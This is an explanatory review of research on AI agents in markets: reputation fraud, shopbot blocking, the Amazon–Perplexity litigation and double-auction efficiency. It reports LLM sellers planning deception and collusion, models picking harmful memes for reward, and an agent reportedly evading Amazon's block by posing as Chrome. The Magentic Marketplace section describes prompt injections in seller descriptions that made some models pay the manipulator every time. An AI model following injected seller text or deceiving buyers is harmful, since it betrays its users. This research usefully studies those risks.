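The dishonest seller earned less from nine false accounts than an average honest seller earned from one account. With three false accounts, it earned under 5 percent of all revenue. With nine, it earned 10 to 17 percent, depending on which model the buyers used, while the three honest sellers earned an average of 28 to 30 percent each. Honest trade probably still suffered, because buyers made about ten bids per round when there were three false accounts and only about six when there were nine.

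Honest sellers kept almost perfect reputations, while those of the false accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers did not consistently use this difference. Karten and colleagues gave buyers a prompt called the Skeptical Guardian, which listed typical prices for each quality level, warned about misleading descriptions and told them to consider reputation. With six false accounts and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer, the prompt reduced the dishonest seller's share of revenue by about 30 percent, and the number of trades changed little. Buyers, who had been losing heavily, came close to breaking even.

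Training added little to detection. The researchers trained a small Qwen 3.5 model with reinforcement learning, adding more false accounts as the model improved. Its detection rate rose from 88 to 92 percent, and it bought from false accounts 11 percent of the time. Detection moved between 87 and 95 percent during training, so the four-point gain could be mostly noise, although holding steady as fraud became more common is also an achievement. The detection and purchase rates add up to about 100 percent, which suggests that "detection" means declining a fraudulent listing. A buyer could do that without realising that several accounts belong to the same seller.

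As in the supply-chain game, the weakness was in a formula, which gave a new account a better reputation than a dishonest one with a history. A marketplace could give new sellers a lower starting reputation or require a deposit from them, but Karten and colleagues kept the starting reputation fixed. They also programmed the fraud and account switching themselves, so the experiment shows how language models respond to an exploit, but not whether a model would have found it on its own.

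### When the prompt supplies part of the idea

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* that models exploited a reputation system without explicit instruction. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds at fixed prices. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller who passed off a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6 instead of the $4 from an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers could leave negative ratings, but these appeared only after a delay.

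Before sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans and looked for five known ways of abusing a reputation system. Every seller planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating would no longer matter. On average, 63.4 percent planned to re-enter under a new identity, and 43.4 percent planned to exploit the period before ratings appeared. Fewer planned to build a reputation on cheap sales before cheating on expensive ones (23.2 percent) or to exploit the delay in ratings (16.2 percent).

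Sellers learned from the prompt that their only objective was profit, that they could advertise any quality regardless of the product's true quality, that buyers would discover the truth only after paying, and how many rounds there would be. The models therefore didn't have to discover that cheating was possible, though they may have worked out when to do it. Questions about their plans could also have suggested some of the abuses.

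The sellers cheated much less than their stated plans called for. Only about 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13 percent, involved a low-quality product sold as high-quality. Every listed product sold in these experiments, so a bad rating never lost a seller a customer, and a seller seeking only profit would have cheated every time. Each seller could afford to make nine low-quality products per round, so if all ten had fully carried out an exit plan at the end, they would have made 90 in the last round. Together they made an average of between 10 and 13 in every round after the first, including those they advertised honestly.

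The sellers' agreement also arose differently from the rush in 2003. The tournament teams built their agents separately and took weeks to converge as they studied one another's games. Lei and colleagues' sellers were ten copies of the same model with the same prompt, so they could begin with the same idea. Cheating sellers hurt buyers, but they didn't hurt one another the way the tournament's heavy buyers had, since there was enough demand for everyone's products.

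In another version of the market, a deposit worked better than reputation alone. Sellers could back a claim of high quality with $8, and a buyer that successfully challenged the claim received the deposit minus a $1 fee. Cheating then lost the seller $2 whenever the buyer challenged it. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, cheating earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once *p* exceeds one quarter. False high-quality sales fell from 46 to 14 per run, and both sides earned more. Like the 2005 supply-chain rules, the deposit made the misleading move itself expensive.

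### Finding a loophole during play

In 2003, people found the loophole and, between rounds, programmed their agents to exploit it. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *About the TAC SCM competition*, teams could not change their agents during a day's games, so any adaptation in that time had to be automatic. An agent could adjust its orders from one game to the next, but Deep Maize's designers had to add its blocking plan themselves.

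A language model could in principle read the rules, notice the discount and change its strategy during the game. There is little evidence that models do this in markets. Neither of the marketplace experiments above shows a model discovering a gap in the rules that its prompt or program didn't already contain.

*MemeEconomy* (2026), a study of a different kind of market by Sakib, Haque and colleagues, suggests that a model may enter a market already inclined to exploit its rules. Ten models chose internet memes to post to simulated online communities and earned points for popularity. In 70 percent of cases, harmful memes had the highest basic payoff when posted to a sympathetic community. The researchers didn't tell the models this, and the prompt warned that moderators might remove harmful posts, but the models often chose harmful memes anyway. The rate rose by an average of 15 percentage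 points when the models had to earn enough points to keep participating.

The models often chose harmful posts from the first round, with no clear trend afterwards, and still did so often after moderators had removed a post. This suggests they did not learn the strategy by playing, and Sakib and colleagues conclude that the models already expected provocative content to be rewarded. Choosing a popular but harmful post is different from exploiting a flaw in trading rules, so the comparison with the supply-chain game is loose.

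Pressure to survive doesn't always make agents less honest. When Lei and colleagues sent their sellers messages about rising fees, a price war or debt, false sales in the market without deposits fell to between 7 and 10 per run. Sellers could also communicate with one another in these runs but not in the earlier ones, so the pressure may not have caused the drop.

In the clearest case of a model adapting during play, the Gemini 3 Flash pricing seller learned to exploit a rival's undercutting rule, which was a weakness in an opponent rather than in the rules of the market. The auction sellers that proposed minimum prices to one another misused a message channel that the prompt had described.

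A direct test would have language models repeatedly play a market game whose rules contain a flaw, giving them the full rules without pointing out the flaw. Heavy use of the flaw in the first game would suggest that the model found it from the rules, while a gradual increase would suggest that it learned from play. The 2003 supply-chain game would be a poor choice because a model's training data may describe the first-day discount.

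## How sellers mislead or shut out buyers' agents

Sellers can also act against a buyer's agent by refusing it access or making their offers hard for it to judge. Online retailers did both to the early shopbots. Amazon now blocks some language-model shopping agents. In experiments, a few sentences in a seller's description were enough to make some models buy from that seller every time.

### The shops that blocked BargainFinder

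BargainFinder, which Andersen Consulting launched in 1995, looked up the price of a music CD at several online shops and showed the results together. Crowston and MacInnes cite it in *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices* as an example of a program that finds the cheapest vendor and so makes a market more efficient. About a third of the shops blocked it. According to the survey by Guttman and colleagues, these shops did not want to compete on price alone, and shoppers who used BargainFinder never saw the other services on their sites. A similar number of little-known shops asked Andersen Consulting to include them.

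The IBM market shows why shops might split in this way. Half of its buyers compare every price and never buy from the most expensive seller, so that seller would lose nothing by hiding its price from them. The cheapest seller would lose most of its customers if it did the same. A shop with high prices can therefore block a shopbot without losing sales, while a cheap or unknown shop has reason to be listed. Many shops have low prices on some products and high prices on others, which may be one reason why numerous vendors appeared to cooperate with uVision, a shopbot for computer products.

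Shops could easily block BargainFinder because its requests all came from one central site. Guttman and colleagues describe how a later shopbot, Jango, avoided this by sending its requests from each shopper's own browser, so they looked like visits from ordinary customers.

### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

The same dispute has returned with agents that can buy as well as look. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and choose and order products. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba sent Perplexity a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), which demanded that it stop and accused it of disguising its agent as Google's Chrome browser. He wrote that Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that evaded the block within 24 hours. If his account is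 right, Perplexity used much the same method as Jango.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. A federal judge agreed that this claim was strong and on March 9, 2026 ordered Perplexity to stop shopping on Amazon while the case continued, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

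The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on August 4. According to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon had cited an earlier case in which the same court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. The judges thought this case was different because they saw Comet's assistant as a tool used by the customer, so Perplexity itself had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make it a crime for ordinary people to shop with an agent.

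The ruling applied only to the anti-hacking law and a similar Californian one, and the court noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who published McCarthy's analysis on his blog, added that the decision invites courts to look closely at what an agent's maker does. If the maker does enough of the work, a court may decide that the maker itself accessed the site.

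On September 10, the appeals court refused Amazon's request to restore the ban. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, which found that a ban "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on November 20, the trial judge suggested that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling, reported on December 1 in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026), dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. No court has made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law.

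In September, Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate the store's conditions of use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Meta had never told it about the agent, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage without being able to see them. Constantin notes that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law in its disputes with Meta and Perplexity.

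### What the retailers stand to lose

One of Amazon's reasons closely resembles the music shops' complaint that a program hid everything they offered besides the price. Kaba's letter says Amazon has spent billions of dollars on a store that helps customers choose by reviews, price, delivery speed, return rates and their own shopping history. He argues that Comet bypasses much of this and may not pick the best price or delivery method. For example, it does not offer to add a product to an upcoming delivery, which can save time and packaging.

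However, the music shops could lose the sale, because BargainFinder might send a customer to a cheaper rival. When Comet buys something in Amazon's store, Amazon still makes the sale but loses the chance to influence what the customer sees along the way, including advertisements. Perplexity claims that this is Amazon's real motive. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express (*Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*), the company said that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

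Perplexity has an obvious interest in describing the case this way, and Kaba's letter doesn't mention advertising. But Amazon's advertising revenue is large, at almost $20 billion a quarter according to Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus*. Amazon is also developing a competing product, so it evidently accepts shopping agents when it controls them. In November 2026, it began letting some US customers shop by text message through its own agent, Alexa for Shopping, which can complete purchases, as CNA reported in *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*.

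Amazon's security argument against Comet has no close equivalent in the 1990s, because BargainFinder read public prices, whereas Comet acts inside a customer's account. Kaba cites press reports that attackers could use Comet to steal data, and that the browser followed an obvious phishing email to a fake site and asked its user for banking details. These risks would exist even if Amazon sold no advertising.

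Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity argues that customers should be free to choose their own AI. The music shops and BargainFinder also disagreed over who decides how a customer compares products. Sellers' commercial motive has partly shifted from avoiding comparison with other shops to controlling how customers choose within one store. It could shift back, since an agent that can shop at Amazon could also check prices elsewhere first.

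### A cheap listing with expensive extras

A seller that lets a shopbot in can still make its prices hard to compare, a practice economists call *obfuscation*. The best-known evidence comes from Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison's *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (2009), a study of computer memory retailers on Pricewatch, a comparison site that listed memory modules from the cheapest up. The Ellisons had about a year of sales and cost data from a retailer that ran more than one shop on the site.

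Basic modules from different shops were close substitutes, so demand was extremely sensitive to price. For the lowest grade of one popular module, the Ellisons estimated an elasticity of roughly −25, meaning that a 1 percent price cut would raise sales by about 25 percent. At that elasticity, a seller that earns only from the listed product should keep a margin of about 4 percent of the price, because the profit from extra sales then roughly offsets the profit lost to a small price cut. At a larger margin, cutting the price would increase profit.

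The retailer did better than this by using the basic module as bait. Customers who clicked on the cheapest offer reached a page that also offered better modules at higher prices, and many chose those instead. Lowering the price of the basic module raised the shop's sales of the better ones. The retailer sold the basic module at close to cost and marked up the better ones by more than 10 percent.

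An invented example shows how this defeats the ranking. Suppose a basic module costs every shop $68. An honest shop lists it for $70 and earns $2 on each sale. Another shop lists it for $65 and appears higher on the page. It loses $3 on each basic module, but 40 percent of its customers upgrade to a $100 module that costs the shop $75. Its average profit per customer is

0.6 × (−$3) + 0.4 × $25 = $8.20.

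A rival could offer the same upgrade for $85, but few customers would find out, because the comparison site shows only the price of the basic module. If the shop cuts its basic price to $64, the new customers it attracts will mostly be bargain hunters who refuse extras. If only 5 percent of them upgrade, the shop loses an average of $2.55 on each new customer. The Ellisons discuss this effect as one reason shops may stop cutting prices before they have given away all their profit on extras.

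Sellers also hid part of the price in unavoidable charges. A shop could list a low price and recover the money through shipping, until Pricewatch required every seller of memory to offer ground shipping for no more than $11. Kephart and colleagues described a table from another shopbot, DealPilot, that listed each combination of bookseller and shipping option separately. A programmer could therefore correct for a hidden charge, but only after recognising it as part of the price.

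### Descriptions written to win over an agent

Language-model agents read what sellers write about themselves, which gives a dishonest seller much more to work with. Bansal and colleagues tested this in Magentic Marketplace, their simulated market for restaurant orders and home repairs, by putting one of five kinds of manipulation in a business's description. Three imitated methods that sellers use on people:

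- **False credentials.** The business claimed awards and certificates that it did not have.
- **Invented popularity.** The description included made-up customer numbers, rankings and reviews.
- **Fear.** The business warned that buying from its competitors was dangerous.

The other two used *prompt injection*, which is text written so that an agent reading it will treat it as an instruction. The basic version told the buyer's assistant to choose the business being described. The stronger version imitated an emergency alert, falsely accused the business's competitors of serious wrongdoing, and told the assistant to avoid them. A sixth group of descriptions was honest, for comparison.

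The researchers counted how many payments the manipulating business received, out of a possible three.

| Assistant's model | Response to credentials, popularity and fear | Response to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little change | Little change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little change | Average of 1.6 payments in the restaurant market with the stronger version |
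| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments | Often sent every payment to the manipulating business |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b | Clear increase, especially from credentials and popularity | Often sent every payment to the manipulating business |

Qwen3-14b rarely managed to pay anyone, so its results reveal little about manipulation.

Resisting manipulation is evidently a separate skill from comparing offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to mislead, but it almost always accepted the first proposal it received, so a seller could win the sale by answering first, without making any false claim.

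The results for false credentials also don't show whether the resistant models could tell fake awards from real ones. An assistant that ignored every award would do just as well in this test. Ignoring them all would be safer for the buyer, but it would also remove the reward for businesses that had earned a real certificate. An assistant in a simulated market has no outside register in which to check an award.

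The researchers wrote all five manipulations in advance and used them on every model, whereas a real seller could try hundreds of descriptions and keep whichever sold best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these five texts, which is encouraging, but the test doesn't show how it would respond to a seller that kept adapting. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may resist manipulation better, though newer attacks may also be more effective.

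### Labels, layout and rewritten listings

A seller can influence an agent without lying. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation shopping site and had models choose products by looking at its pages. They varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. Randomizing these changes let them attribute differences in what the models bought to the changes.

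In Allouah and colleagues' study, all the models favored products in the top row, but the favored column varied by model. In Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, the stronger models chose each of three identical businesses in a search list about equally often. Layout could explain the difference, since Allouah and colleagues' agents had to interpret a page designed for people. Whatever the cause, a store cannot assume that one position is best for every agent, although this is roughly true for human shoppers using a ranked list.

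The models were less likely to choose a product when a label showed that the seller had paid for its placement, and more likely to when a label showed that the store endorsed it. Lower prices and better ratings also helped, as they do with people, but the size of the effect varied widely between models.

The researchers then gave a seller its own agent, which made small changes to product descriptions to suit the buyer's model. In some cases this substantially increased the product's share of sales, although the product was the same. Such changes may be honest, since a description that puts the relevant facts first could help an agent find the right product. They become a problem when sales depend more on how well a listing suits the model than on the product. If every seller uses the same method, their gains may largely cancel out.

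Educating Silicon's *Selling to Agents*, an opinion essay, suggests that exploiting buyers' agents could become a large industry. A language model stays the same between releases, so any odd preference may last long enough for sellers to find and exploit it. The essay also suggests that emotional persuasion and social proof probably won't sway agents. Bansal and colleagues' results support this for the stronger models but contradict it for GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b.

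### Agents that learned to read advertisements

In 2000, Kephart and colleagues expected software agents to pay websites for the services they used, because banner advertising, the sites' usual source of income, would not work on agents "unless they learn to read ads".

Language-model agents can read advertising without special training because developers trained the models to read text of every kind, and advertising is text or can contain it. The prediction that buyers' agents would ignore advertising was reasonable for a program that extracted prices from fixed places on a page, but a language-model agent usually has to read the rest of the page to find out what it is buying.

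An agent can read an advertisement without favouring its sponsor, though. If agents avoid products labelled as sponsored, as Allouah and colleagues found, a seller that pays for a place in the top row gets a better position but also a label that counts against it. Whether its sales rise depends on which effect is stronger in the customer's model. Sellers might then prefer to pay for rewritten descriptions, which carry no such label and bring the store no advertising income. Perplexity's remark about eyeballs therefore exaggerates the difference between agents and people, but Amazon's advertising business could still suffer.

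The results also suggest that if agents trust a store's own endorsements, the store could direct sales by choosing which products to endorse. The store would then still influence a buyer who used an outside agent, even if that agent ignored every paid advertisement.

### Hiding a number and making an argument

The memory shops and the dishonest restaurants used different methods to get a buyer to choose an offer that looked better than it was. Pricewatch's comparison software correctly put the lowest listed price first, but the shops had moved their profit to something the list didn't include. The wording on a shop's page couldn't change the order of the list, because the software didn't use that wording to rank offers.

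Prompt injection changes an agent's decision by adding text to the seller's description, without altering the numbers. A language model receives both its customer's request and the seller's description as text, so it may follow an instruction from the seller. The early shopbots did not have this weakness, though sellers misled them in other ways. False credentials and invented reviews are closer to ordinary dishonest advertising, which misled people long before software could read it.

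The remedies also differ. Pricewatch's limit on shipping charges worked because it brought the listed price closer to what the buyer would pay. A complete price in a standard format would still help a language-model agent, but it wouldn't protect an agent that follows instructions in the product description. That protection requires software that keeps the seller's text separate from the customer's instructions, or a marketplace that checks claims before agents see them. The memory shops persuaded only some customers to upgrade, but a description that gets past these defenses on one copy of a model is likely to work on most other copies, so it could redirect the purchases of everyone who uses that model.

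The ability to read also gives buyers' agents an advantage that shopbots lacked. An agent can open the shop's page, look for a handling fee or a restocking charge, ask for the total and turn down an upgrade its user doesn't need. In the invented example above, the shop that lists its basic module for $65 loses $3 on each basic sale and makes $25 on each upgrade, so it needs about 11 percent of its customers to upgrade to break even. If nearly all its customers used agents that bought only the basic module, the shop would have to raise its listed price.

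There is some evidence that agents can find what a price ranking misses. In Magentic Marketplace, assistants had to ask about amenities such as live music. The proprietary models did better than the rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, which is roughly how a shopbot would choose.

That result involved missing amenities, not concealed fees, and the businesses had no reason to hide the answer. A seller that profits from a fee might mention it late, describe it vaguely or argue that it is good value. Research on bargaining covers that kind of persuasion. Agents' habit of accepting the first proposal would also waste much of the benefit, since learning one shop's full price helps little if the agent never asks for another's.

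If agents become good at finding hidden charges, sellers that depend on those charges will have the same reason to block agents that the music shops had to block BargainFinder. The August ruling against Amazon makes hacking law harder to use against agents, but a shop can still forbid them in its terms of service, and an agent that obeys the ban cannot read the page where the fee appears.

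## Whether markets of software traders trade efficiently

A market can fail to bring the right buyers and sellers together even when every offer is public and nobody misleads anyone. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s with the double auction, in which a trade occurs when a buyer's bid meets a seller's ask. Most large stock exchanges work this way. In the 1990s, programs that bid at random did almost as well as people under these rules, but some recent language models have done much worse than people.

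### Counting the gains from trade

Suppose three buyers each want one unit of a good and will pay up to $100, $80 and $60. Three sellers have one unit each and will accept no less than $30, $50 and $70. If the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, the combined gain is ($100 + $80) − ($30 + $50) = $100. No other set of trades produces a larger gain, because the third buyer will pay at most $60 and the third seller will accept no less than $70.

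*Allocative efficiency* is the gain that the traders achieve as a share of this maximum. Prices don't affect it directly, since they only divide each gain between buyer and seller. (Consumer welfare in Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, counted only the customers' side.)

If only the $100 buyer and the $30 seller trade, the gain is $70 and efficiency is 70 percent. Too many trades can also reduce efficiency. Suppose the $60 buyer buys from the $30 seller, the $100 buyer from the $50 seller, and the $80 buyer from the $70 seller. All six traders can profit, but the gains add up to only $30 + $50 + $10 = $90.

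Exactly two buyers and two sellers want to trade at any price between $60 and $70, so these are the equilibrium prices. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith showed that small groups of people who knew only their own price limits soon traded close to the equilibrium price. According to a 2011 review for the British government, Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, people in such experiments typically come very close to 100 percent efficiency after one or two rounds.

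### Random bidders and a program that waited

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked in 1993 how much of this success depended on the traders' intelligence. They replaced the people with "zero-intelligence" programs that named random prices. One version could name any price, and prices in its markets followed no pattern. The other could not bid more than the good was worth to it or offer to sell for less than the good cost it. Markets of these constrained programs were about as efficient as markets of people, and their prices moved towards equilibrium within each round. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came mainly from the rules of the auction.

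In the three-buyer market, for example, the only pair that cannot trade at a profit is the $60 buyer and the $70 seller. If the traders refuse to trade at a loss and continue until no profitable trade remains, either those two are left without a trade and the total gain is $100, or everyone trades and the total gain is $90. Efficiency is therefore at least 90 percent, however poorly they bid. Random bidders reach the point where no profitable trade remains because they eventually name prices that others will accept.

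In 1997, the computer scientist Dave Cliff showed that the constrained programs can miss the equilibrium price in other, quite ordinary markets, depending on the buyers' and sellers' price limits. He designed a program called ZIP ("zero-intelligence plus") that avoided these failures by raising or lowering its profit margin in response to market activity. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that Gode and Sunder themselves had found individual profits to be further from their equilibrium levels than in markets of people. Critics also objected that Gode and Sunder had counted the refusal to trade at a loss among the rules of the market, when it is part of a trader's judgement.

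The Santa Fe Institute held a contest with a $10,000 prize for programs that traded in a double auction. The winner, Todd Kaplan's "Sniper", waited until the best bid and ask were close together, the best ask was below the lowest price of the previous round, or time was running out. It then accepted the best available offer if the profit was large enough. This simple strategy beat programs that forecast prices or learned from experience.

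But the Sniper needs other traders to make offers. Foresight explains that in a market containing only Snipers, no one makes an offer until just before the close, and the burst of trading then does not bring prices to equilibrium. So the strategy that earns the most for one trader can make the market work badly if everyone adopts it, even though a market can work well with random bidding, which takes no skill.

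### Programs against people

*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM, 2001) describes the first experiments in which people and programs traded in the same double auction. The programs were versions of ZIP and GD. GD estimates how likely each possible price is to be accepted and weighs that against the profit. The programs consistently gained significantly more than the people.

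This surprised the researchers because markets of only people and markets of only programs had both been almost perfectly efficient. But efficiency measures only the total gain, so it can't be used to predict which group will gain more when the two trade together. Trades in the mixed markets also continued to occur far from the equilibrium price, which hadn't happened when either group traded on its own.

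De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, followed up IBM's work with newer programs and reported that one of them, Adaptive-Aggressive, dominated. Foresight's experiments suggest that the programs beat people mainly because they were faster, and perhaps also because of how the tests were designed. When traders received their orders gradually instead of all at once, the programs were no longer clearly better. Like the fastest pricebots, IBM's traders may have won partly by acting before anyone else.

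### Language models in Smith's auction

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* repeats one of Smith's experiments, with language models as the traders. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers have price limits from $0.75 to $3.25, spaced 25 cents apart. The equilibrium is six trades at $2. Each trader knows its own limit and sees every past offer, but doesn't know the other traders' limits.

Each round has up to 300 turns. At each turn, the software picks a random trader that hasn't yet traded and lets it make an offer, which must improve on the best bid or ask. The researchers ran ten five-round experiments with each of three models, and all the traders in a market used the same model.

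| Traders | Average trades per round | Average price, first and last round | Price dispersion, first and last round | Efficiency, worst and best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | $2.33, $2.13 | 27.6%, 11.7% | 79%, 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 to 5.4 | $1.94, $2.24 | 24.7%, 28.1% | 58%, 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | $2.00, $1.82 | 20.1%, 15.6% | 36%, 67% |
| People in Smith's experiment | 5 to 7 | $1.80, $2.03 | 11.8%, 3.5% | Not given |

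Price dispersion is the typical distance of trades from $2, as a percentage of $2. The average price can be near $2 even when individual trades are far above and below it, as in GPT-5.4's first round. Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices moved clearly towards equilibrium, and by the end they were still about three times as dispersed as people's. Surprisingly, the smallest model did best, but the study compared too few models to show that size was the reason.

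The larger models often failed to trade. Most improvements to the best bid or ask were one cent, and GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap between them had almost closed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted offers across gaps of about 50 cents on average. If every trade required closing a $1 gap one cent at a time, 300 turns would allow only three trades, about as many as GPT-5.4 made. The researchers acknowledge that more turns might have helped GPT-5.4.

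Missing trades explain only part of the lost efficiency. The maximum gain in this market is $7.50, and the best three trades would gain $2.50 + $2.00 + $1.50 = $6.00, or 80 percent of it. In the third round, GPT-5.4 averaged three trades but only 56 percent efficiency, so many of the units must have gone to or come from the wrong traders. Such trades seem to account for most of the efficiency GPT-5.4 mini lost. It averaged 6.2 trades in the last round, although the best five would have captured the whole gain.

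Buyers and sellers also behaved differently. With GPT-5.4 mini, over 90 percent of sellers' improvements were one cent, while nearly 40 percent of buyers' improvements were more than 25 cents. Sellers made about three times as many offers as buyers. Since every trade has one buyer and one seller, a buyer's offer was roughly three times as likely to lead to a trade. The two sides had mirror-image limits, so the market gave neither an advantage.

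Offers outside a trader's limit are a less likely cause of the shortfall. The auction software would have accepted such offers, but the prompt prohibited them, and the study attributes none of the lost efficiency to them.

### The same models under different rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how much the rules matter by giving four buyers and four sellers the same values and costs in each of five kinds of market. In the *call market*, everyone submitted one sealed offer, and software matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. In the double auction, traders took one turn each per round, in random order. In bilateral bargaining, random pairs exchanged offers once, simultaneously.

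| Model | Call market | Double auction | Bilateral bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 89.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3% | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 81.4% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 35.2% | 81.0% |
| Average | 88.6% | 71.5% | 56.4% |

The call market was the most efficient on average because its software chose which trades to make. In the three-buyer market above, suppose the buyers bid $85, $70 and $50 and the sellers ask $45, $60 and $75. Every trader is holding out for a better price than its limit, but the software still finds the two best trades. In the double auction, a trader that holds out in the same way can waste its only turn.

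Gode and Sunder were therefore right that market rules can make up for a lot of poor trading. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the call market and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the double auction, so the trader also matters, and a good score under one set of rules is weak evidence of how a model will do under another.

In the other two markets, one side posted prices and the other could only accept a price or pass. Buyers got 83.7 percent of the gains from trade when sellers posted prices and 14.3 percent when buyers did. The side that set the price therefore got the smaller share, whereas in Rubinstein's bargaining model the side that proposes first has an advantage. Both markets were only about 66 percent efficient, mainly because too few compatible buyers and sellers found each other.

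### Would random bidding do better?

Neither of these studies tested random bidders. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) tested them in a simulated double auction where households trade electricity. In the first episodes, the language models traded more electricity than both the random bidders and a simple learning program, which had to spend time trying out prices.

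More trading doesn't necessarily mean higher efficiency, as the example with three trades showed. Language-model sellers also pushed prices further above equilibrium as the simulation continued. The study therefore shows that language models can start trading faster than random bidders, but not that they capture more of the possible gains.

In Smith's auction, random bidders would probably complete more trades than GPT-5.4. If the best ask is $2.10, a buyer that bids at random between zero and its limit of $3.25 has a 35 percent chance of meeting the ask with each bid. A trader gets at least 13 turns on average in a full round, and the chance of missing 13 times is under 1 percent. GPT-5.4 in that position would often raise the best bid by a cent and wait. Random bidders would rarely run out of time, but they would also make some wrong trades, so this calculation doesn't establish their efficiency.

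The early programs had a milder form of this weakness. In 1994, Gode and Sunder had people design trading programs and compared them with random bidders. Foresight reports that the two were about equally efficient, but the designed programs needed more offers per trade. Trying to get a better price takes extra offers, which does little harm unless the round ends before the trade is made.

Filling a market with copies of one model may further reduce efficiency. If the model tends to wait for the other side to concede, every trader waits, much as in a market of Snipers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* didn't mix models, so this explanation remains untested.

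The failure to reach equilibrium also complicates research on collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could chat, but the same models might have missed the equilibrium price even without colluding.

### When prices depend on expectations

In the markets above, each trader has a fixed value for the good. A share is different because a trader may buy it only to resell it. All holders receive the same dividends, so trading it mostly moves money between traders and creates little joint gain. Researchers therefore measure how far the share's price is from its *fundamental value*, which is what its future payments are worth. A bubble forms when traders pay more than the fundamental value because they expect the price to keep rising.

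In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade a share that paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period, while cash earned 5 percent interest. The share's fundamental value was therefore 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. In each market, 20 copies of one model traded for 30 periods. The root-mean-square deviation of prices from 14 was less than 1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and about 5 with GPT-3.5. For the average price in 19 markets of human traders, it was about 21.

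Henning and colleagues conclude that language models don't trade like people and tend to use less varied strategies. This difference helped the models here but hurt them in Smith's auction, where they failed to reach the equilibrium that people reached. GPT-3.5, Grok-2 and Mistral Large still produced small bubbles, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before its price recovered.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found much larger bubbles with other models. Their market has no bids or asks. Six agents forecast the next period's price, earn money for accuracy, and thereby determine the current price:

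price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05.

If everyone forecasts a price of 60, the fundamental value, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so an unrealistic forecast nearly comes true. In a goods auction, a high price attracts sellers and drives away buyers, but in this market, expecting a high price helps create one.

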